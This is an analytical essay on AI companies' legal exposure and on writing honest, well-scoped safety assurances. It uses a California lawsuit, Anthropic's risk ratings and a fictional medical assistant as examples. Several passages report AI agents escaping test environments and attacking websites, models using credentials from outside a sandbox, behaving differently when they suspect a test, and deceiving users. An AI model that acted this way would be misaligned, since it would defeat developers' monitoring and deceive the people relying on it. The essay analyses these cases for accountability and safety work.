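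The most useful document may be OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks. California alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that is right, the state would not need to argue about how good the monitoring was. OpenAI might answer that the requirement did not apply to these experiments or had not yet taken effect, and a judge could decide that by reading the framework and the company's records.

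The two sides could also disagree about whether people have to do the monitoring. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If OpenAI did the same, it could say that its oversight never stopped. The state would reply that most people understand "oversight" to mean that somebody will notice an attack lasting two and a half days.

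California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The failure rate depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be one in 100 if it ran 8,000 tests, but one in a million if it ran 80 million. Until that total is known, the count is weak evidence against a claim that escapes are rare. It would be much stronger evidence against a claim that the company always kept control. Failures that OpenAI discovered only after July do not show what it knew when it gave the assurances.

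The state accuses OpenAI of withholding the details and says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A lawsuit gives the state another way to demand the records, under a judge's supervision.

California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, as well as penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. In a California case over Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge imposed $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, counted largely by estimating how many misleading communications the company had sent out. The penalties came to about $344 million, of which an appeal court upheld about $302 million in 2022. If a judge found that OpenAI had repeated a misleading assurance 100,000 times, the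 maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

### Warnings used as evidence

On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked the same San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they mostly quote what the companies' leaders have said about danger. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Amodei put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups' complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, accepts these warnings as correct, stating that "Defendants are not wrong".

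Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its statements about AI risks might be used against it in litigation. Within weeks, the groups cited Anthropic's warning, in an amended version of the prospectus, that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements differ widely in what they can prove. The head of a car company who says that road accidents kill more than a million people a year is not admitting that the brakes on its latest model fail, though an engineer's email about the brakes might be such an admission. Altman made his 2015 remark before OpenAI had built any model, so it is not evidence of whether a particular test environment was secure in July 2026. California's allegation that OpenAI missed specific signs of escape in the preceding weeks is far stronger evidence of knowledge, if the state can prove it.

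General warnings are more useful for rebutting a claim of ignorance. California alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company with that record would struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined its agents attacking someone, whether it used a state-of-the-art argument in America or the development-risk defence in Europe.

The groups also argue that the companies cannot protect the public because their models are "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". That conclusion is too broad, as Waymo's crash record shows. But the argument is stronger for agents that can search for ways out of a test environment, because past tests may be a poor guide to what a more capable agent will try next.

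The case also faces obstacles unrelated to candour. Since 2004, private parties suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, though the attorney general does not. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, so the groups may meet it. However, judges can refuse to decide questions of complex economic policy under this law, and the companies will surely argue that legislators should decide whether to halt the development of advanced AI.

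### Whether the law punishes candour

A company might conclude from the Public Citizen complaint that its executives should stop talking about risk, but whether they should depends on what the company fears being sued for.

Candour about risks protects a company against claims of deception. If OpenAI had told parents in its advertisements that the teen protections sometimes fail, and how, Florida would have a much weaker case. But the warning has to reach the people who heard the reassurance and address the same danger. Knowing that Altman worries about human extinction doesn't help a parent judge whether ChatGPT might discuss self-harm with a teenager.

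Candour gives a company much less protection if it releases a dangerous product anyway. Suppose the medical-advice company announces that its assistant misses some heart attacks, then releases it without the emergency filter that would have caught most of them. It has deceived nobody, but it may still be liable for negligence or defective design because it left out the filter. Its announcement would make it easier to prove that it knew about the missed heart attacks.

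If the company had said nothing, the user's lawyers could still have demanded its test results. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy who was badly burned when a Ford Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire. Ford had not warned the public, but the jury saw evidence that the company's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable. A company that avoids running such tests can still be liable, since many of these rules cover dangers it should have known about.

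Keeping quiet about risks has some legal advantages. Plaintiffs generally have to set out a plausible case before they can demand a company's internal documents, and public warnings help them do so. A warning can also support punitive damages, because it suggests that the company consciously disregarded the danger. A company that is honest about risks may therefore face some lawsuits it could have avoided by keeping quiet, even if this disadvantage is smaller than executives fear.

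The California suit contains both kinds of claim. The deception claim depends mostly on OpenAI's assurances that it controlled its tests, but without them the state could still argue that the tests were a public nuisance. OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks add fairly little to the state's case, because the state alleges that the company knew from its own experience how the models behaved.

Under American law, a customer who falls on a shop's broken step generally cannot use the shopkeeper's later repair to prove negligence, because otherwise shopkeepers might leave steps broken. Legislators could write a similar rule for warnings about AI. But a broad version would let a company announce that its product was dangerous, keep selling it unchanged, and then stop the jury from hearing about the announcement. A narrower rule might exclude only general predictions about the future of AI. Judges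 can already exclude such predictions case by case if they are more likely to inflame a jury than to help it, and could reasonably exclude Musk's remark about the demon on that ground.

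## How to write a safety assurance that is true and defensible

A company that wants to be candid about safety has to word its claims so that its evidence supports them. It can do this by publishing an assurance. An assurance is a safety claim that the company intends others to rely on, stated with its evidence, scope and limits.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ mainly in how much they assert about situations that nobody has tested.

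| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence the company needs | Must it understand the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | "Two doctors read every test conversation" | Records of the work | No |
| What it observed | "They found no dangerous advice in 3,000 conversations" | The full results, and a check on how much the doctors miss | No |
| How often to expect harm | "At most one conversation in 800 will contain dangerous advice" | A random sample of real use, and a reason to think that later use will be similar | Not for use like the sample, but it would help a great deal with anything else |
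| How the system compares with an alternative | "It gives dangerous advice less often than a nurse on the telephone" | Results for both on the same cases, with the same graders | No, for cases like those tested |
| Safety without qualification | "Our assistant is safe" | Grounds for ruling out serious harm in any use | Yes, and even that may not be enough |

Claims about what a company did are the easiest to prove, but people still get them wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that testers had red-teamed, or deliberately attacked, the software that monitors the company's models. Three days later the company corrected the text, because the testers had attacked only one key component. The correction made the claim much narrower, since testing one component is not a test of the full system.

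A safety comparison can be true on average and still mislead the people at greatest risk. Suppose doctors grade 1,000 calls to nurses and find dangerous advice in 12. They then give the assistant the same 1,000 problems and find dangerous advice in 3. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, and allowing for chance it could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7, so the company can fairly claim that its assistant did better overall. But if all three of the assistant's failures came from the 50 callers with chest pain, and the nurses failed only one of those callers, the assistant did worse for that group. The company should report the results for emergencies separately.

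Companies should usually avoid claiming without qualification that a product is safe, because even products that engineers understand completely can injure people. Ladders are well understood, yet people fall off them every day. If a company could fully explain its AI medical assistant, it could predict the assistant's answers, but to call the assistant safe it would also have to know what frightened users will do after reading them.

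Much overstatement comes from moving down the table to a stronger claim. An engineer reports that the tests found no dangerous advice, a manager concludes that dangerous advice is rare, and the marketing department writes that the system is "safe". The maker of the painkiller Talwin got into trouble in much the same way.

### Rewriting the three statements

The fictional medical-advice company has been making three statements: "Our assistant is safe" (A), "Reviewers found no dangerous advice in 3,000 representative test conversations" (B) and "We believe the risk of serious harm is low" (C). Suppose that before its launch on 1 February 2027 it replaces them with this:

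> This assurance covers version 1.4 of our assistant with its standard settings. The assistant is for adults asking in English whether a non-urgent problem needs a doctor, and is not for use in an emergency. We drew 3,000 conversations at random, one per patient, from a trial of this version at six Irish clinics. Two doctors read each conversation and found no dangerous advice. They miss about one dangerous answer in ten, so these results do not rule out dangerous advice in up to one conversation in 800. We also described 500 emergencies in slang or unusual words, and in four of them the assistant failed to recommend urgent care. It can miss a heart attack. If you have chest pain, you should call 112 immediately, even if the assistant tells you to wait. We cannot fully explain how the assistant reaches its answers, or predict which other wordings it will get wrong. We believe the risk of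 serious harm is low for non-urgent questions, but we do not make that claim about emergencies. We employ the doctors who read the conversations. A university hospital checked how we chose the conversations and counted the results, but did not repeat the tests. Each month our doctors will read 1,000 recent conversations chosen at random. If they find more than three dangerous answers, we will withdraw this assurance and tell users the same day. We will replace the assurance before we release a new version, and by 1 August 2027 in any case.

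Statement A has gone, because the company has no evidence for it.

The version number matters because test results don't carry over to a changed model. The settings matter too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is for approved organisations. A test of how readily Fable helps with a cyberattack would therefore be a poor guide to how readily Mythos would help. A hospital that changes the assistant's instructions would also need new tests.

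The company describes the intended use so that readers know which conversations the figures cover. This description does not free it from responsibility for other uses. Some people with chest pain will ask the assistant anyway, and American and European courts consider foreseeable use as well as intended use.

Readers of statement B had to trust the company's judgement that the conversations were "representative". The new text gives the source of the conversations, so a reader in Glasgow can decide whether Irish patients describe their symptoms much as local patients do. Taking one conversation per patient prevents a few frequent users from supplying a large share of the sample.

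To find out how many dangerous answers its doctors miss, the company hid 100 answers it knew were dangerous among other conversations, and the doctors caught 90. If they catch 90% of dangerous answers and find none in 3,000 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/(0.9 × 3,000), or one in 900. The company rounded this up to one in 800 because the 90% is an estimate.

The 500 emergencies are a harder test than the clinic trial, and the company reports them separately so that the good result does not obscure the bad one. Four failures in 500 is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.8%. Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results alongside good ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model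 tested. It also reports that the model refused malicious requests least often, in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies to its products.

The admission that nobody can fully explain the assistant is useful to readers because the company also states what follows from it. "Our model is a neural network with billions of parameters" would be equally true, but a patient would learn nothing from it. The company can still make Statement C, but only about the questions on which it has reassuring evidence.

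The company says that a university hospital reviewed the tests, and it also discloses that the doctors are its own employees. Mentioning only the hospital's review would have been a half-truth, because readers are entitled to know who paid the doctors, even if the doctors are scrupulous.

The rule for withdrawing the assurance uses a number because people who have just launched a product can easily find reasons to wait. The company can calculate in advance how well the rule will work. If the true failure rate is one in 800, the monthly check has only about a 3% chance of raising a false alarm. If the rate has risen to one in 100, the check has about a 98% chance of detecting the rise. But if the rate has only doubled, to one in 400, the check would trigger a withdrawal in only about one month in five, so the company should also investigate complaints.

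An assurance can also turn out to be wrong when its author looks harder at old evidence. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, but its account of 9 September added a fourth, which the first search had missed. As far as anyone knows, the first disclosure was honest but incomplete. Dating an assurance helps with this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the company's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

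### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The rating covers catastrophes that a misaligned model might cause, so a clinic could not treat it as an assurance about medical advice.

One of the tests used a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

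The fall from 39% is a real improvement unless the test was tiny, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% probably means nothing. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios, the result for Mythos 5.2 would be 31 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4.4% because of chance.

It is harder to know whether the improvement carries over to ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model may leave the sandbox less often because it has become better behaved, or because it behaves better when it suspects a test. Readers cannot separate the two explanations using Anthropic's published figures because, as cheema complained, the company gave almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

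Readers can judge the assessment more easily if they sort its statements into facts, inferences and opinions.

| Anthropic's statement | What it is |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | A fact about those scenarios |
| Awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts | An inference from the model's internal activity |
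| More frequent suspicion of tests makes real-world behaviour harder to predict | An inference, and a sound one |
| In a biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | A fact about what they said, but only weak evidence that they were right |
| The risk is low | An opinion |

The 43% depends on a judge, which scored from 1 to 10 how clearly the model's awareness of a test was connected to something it did. Anthropic counted scores of 6 or more. The scores are facts, but nobody can check directly whether they describe what happened inside the model.

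The history of the rating shows how little one word can convey. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low" in June, although the summary of the model's system card mistakenly listed it as "low" until 25 June. In its August risk report, the company raised its rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 therefore had a lower risk rating at its release than Mythos 5.2, even though it left the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

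Anthropic's change of rating is defensible, even admirable. A company that learns its tests missed something should become less confident, even if its next model does better on those tests. But customers would conclude that the newer model was more dangerous if they compared only the two ratings, and less dangerous if they compared only the percentages.

The rating also depends on judgement in a way that the percentages do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". On biological weapons, he wants Anthropic to say what higher score would have led it to apply a stricter category. This is the strongest criticism of ratings in words, because if a company does not state beforehand which result would change its rating, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests could have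 changed it.

Outside evaluators checked only part of the assessment. METR (2026) used access to Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic to examine how well the model can do AI research. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model probably cannot fully automate that work. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR was unpaid, so it had no fee to protect, but it discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, which gave Anthropic some influence over the findings. The evaluation does not independently support the misalignment rating, which is a separate question.

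On this evidence, Anthropic could defend "low" as an honest opinion, since it published both its reasons and grounds for doubt. The word would be much harder to defend if a salesperson repeated it without the doubts or applied it to a different kind of harm.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025 and now several model generations old, uses a different kind of rating. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model might be able to do before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the danger that remains after them, so both ratings could be true of the same model.

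OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's reasoning model deceived users in 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. It measured this on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, so the figure is a better guide to ordinary use than a result from a weakened sandbox. But OpenAI looked for deception by having software read the model's written reasoning, so it would miss any deception that did not appear there.

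### Safety cases

A rating such as "low" is the conclusion of an argument, and companies in other industries have long had to write that argument out. The written argument is called a safety case, and it uses evidence to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988 and 167 people died.

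The medical-advice company might start its safety case with the claim that version 1.4 is acceptably safe for adults with non-urgent problems. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the assistant rarely gives dangerous advice on these problems and that a filter catches people who turn out to have an emergency. It would then list the evidence for each claim, such as the clinic trial or a test of the filter. A critic can then dispute a particular step in the argument instead of arguing about whether the product is "safe".

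Writing out the steps can also reveal an assumption that nobody noticed. Suppose the assistant misses 0.8% of oddly worded emergencies and the filter misses 10% of emergencies in general. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 0.08%, which is correct only if the two systems fail independently. If odd wording also confuses the filter, it may miss half of the emergencies that the assistant missed, and the combined rate is then 0.4%, five times as high. A company that does not understand the two systems well enough to predict whether they share a weakness has to test them together.

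In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the main arguments for AI safety cases into four types. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth type, meant for the future, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

Developers don't need to understand a model's mechanisms to argue that it is too incapable to cause serious harm, but this argument gets weaker as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and reported that, using these tasks, it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model, though some of its other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 could not reliably automate long research projects. Opacity does the most damage to the argument that a capable model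 will behave well, because developers have to infer from tests how the model will behave when it believes nobody is testing it.

Anthropic's August risk report is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations. The company claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that if such misalignment had gone unnoticed, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The weaker wording makes sense because a model with hidden aims might work against the safeguards, so the company cannot treat them as an independent layer of protection.

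A detailed argument can still be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. AI developers face the same temptation to assume safety when a product is already popular and the safety case is the last document needed before launch.

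### Model reports and audits

The European Union asks developers for something similar to a safety case. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter must give a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, for any model that poses a "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

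In the model report, the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This requirement would meet part of Mowshowitz's criticism, because the developer has to think, before anything goes wrong, about what would change its mind. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe the justification has failed, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. But the public may see only a summary, and the report mostly doesn't cover a medical assistant's ordinary mistakes.

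The code also requires developers to decide who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Smaller companies could usefully copy the distinction between owning a risk and providing assurance about it. For example, a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not certify that the tests were adequate.

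An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further and will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is the first American state law of its kind.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor does. Auditors who only read the medical-advice company's records could confirm that two doctors read 3,000 conversations. If they drew a new sample and had other doctors read it, they could also find out whether the original doctors had been too lenient. They could also write test questions that the company had not thought of. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan may give a clean report to a company whose plan is poor. The published audit should therefore state which of these checks the auditor made.

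Auditors' financial ties to the developer are another difficulty. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Rules that keep auditors from selling other services to the developer would help. But an AI auditor also needs expertise and access to the model, and few people outside the laboratories have both for the largest models.

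### Objections to careful wording

Hardly anyone will read the company's assurance in full. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed the clause.

People use information better when it is short and contains the figures they need. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested this in 2009 with advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some people saw the usual advertisements with dense small print, and others saw a one-page table of each drug's benefits and side effects. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of those who saw the table chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others.

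The company should therefore put its most important findings where customers will see them: "Doctors found no dangerous advice in 3,000 trial conversations. The chatbot can still miss a heart attack. In an emergency, call 112." The full assurance can be one click away, for hospitals and anyone else who wants to check it. The short version has to be fair by itself, because regulators judge an advertisement by its overall impression.

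A more serious worry is that disclosure may make companies behave worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers to talk people into overestimating the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this arrangement exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A developer might likewise publish a long list of limitations and then feel free to release a poor product.

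A specific disclosure opens a developer to more scrutiny than a general disclaimer does. A developer can say "AI can make mistakes" about an excellent assistant or a terrible one. If it reports that its assistant "missed 4 of 500 emergencies", a hospital can ask for a competitor's figure and buy the competitor's product if that figure is lower. This only works if companies run comparable tests, which they mostly don't at present, so it would help if regulators or hospitals agreed on a common set.

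Company lawyers will rightly object that the same sentence gives an injured person evidence. It would be much more damaging than a chief executive's remark about the future of humanity, because it describes the fault that later hurt someone. But a court could order the company to hand over its test records anyway, and if the company had published only the clean trial, the injured person could also use the four hidden failures to support a claim for a half-truth. Laws that require every large developer to report or submit to an audit also reduce the advantage of silence, because fewer competitors can keep quiet.

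The assurance would not protect the company from product liability. Suppose the user with chest pain reads all of it, asks the assistant anyway on 20 May 2027, and waits as it advises. Claims that the company misled the user or broke a promise would probably fail. But the four missed emergencies show that the company knew before the launch that unusual wording could hide an emergency, so it could hardly use the development-risk defence. The user's lawyer could also argue that the company should have installed a filter. The warning might reduce the compensation, since courts can take an injured person's own carelessness into account.
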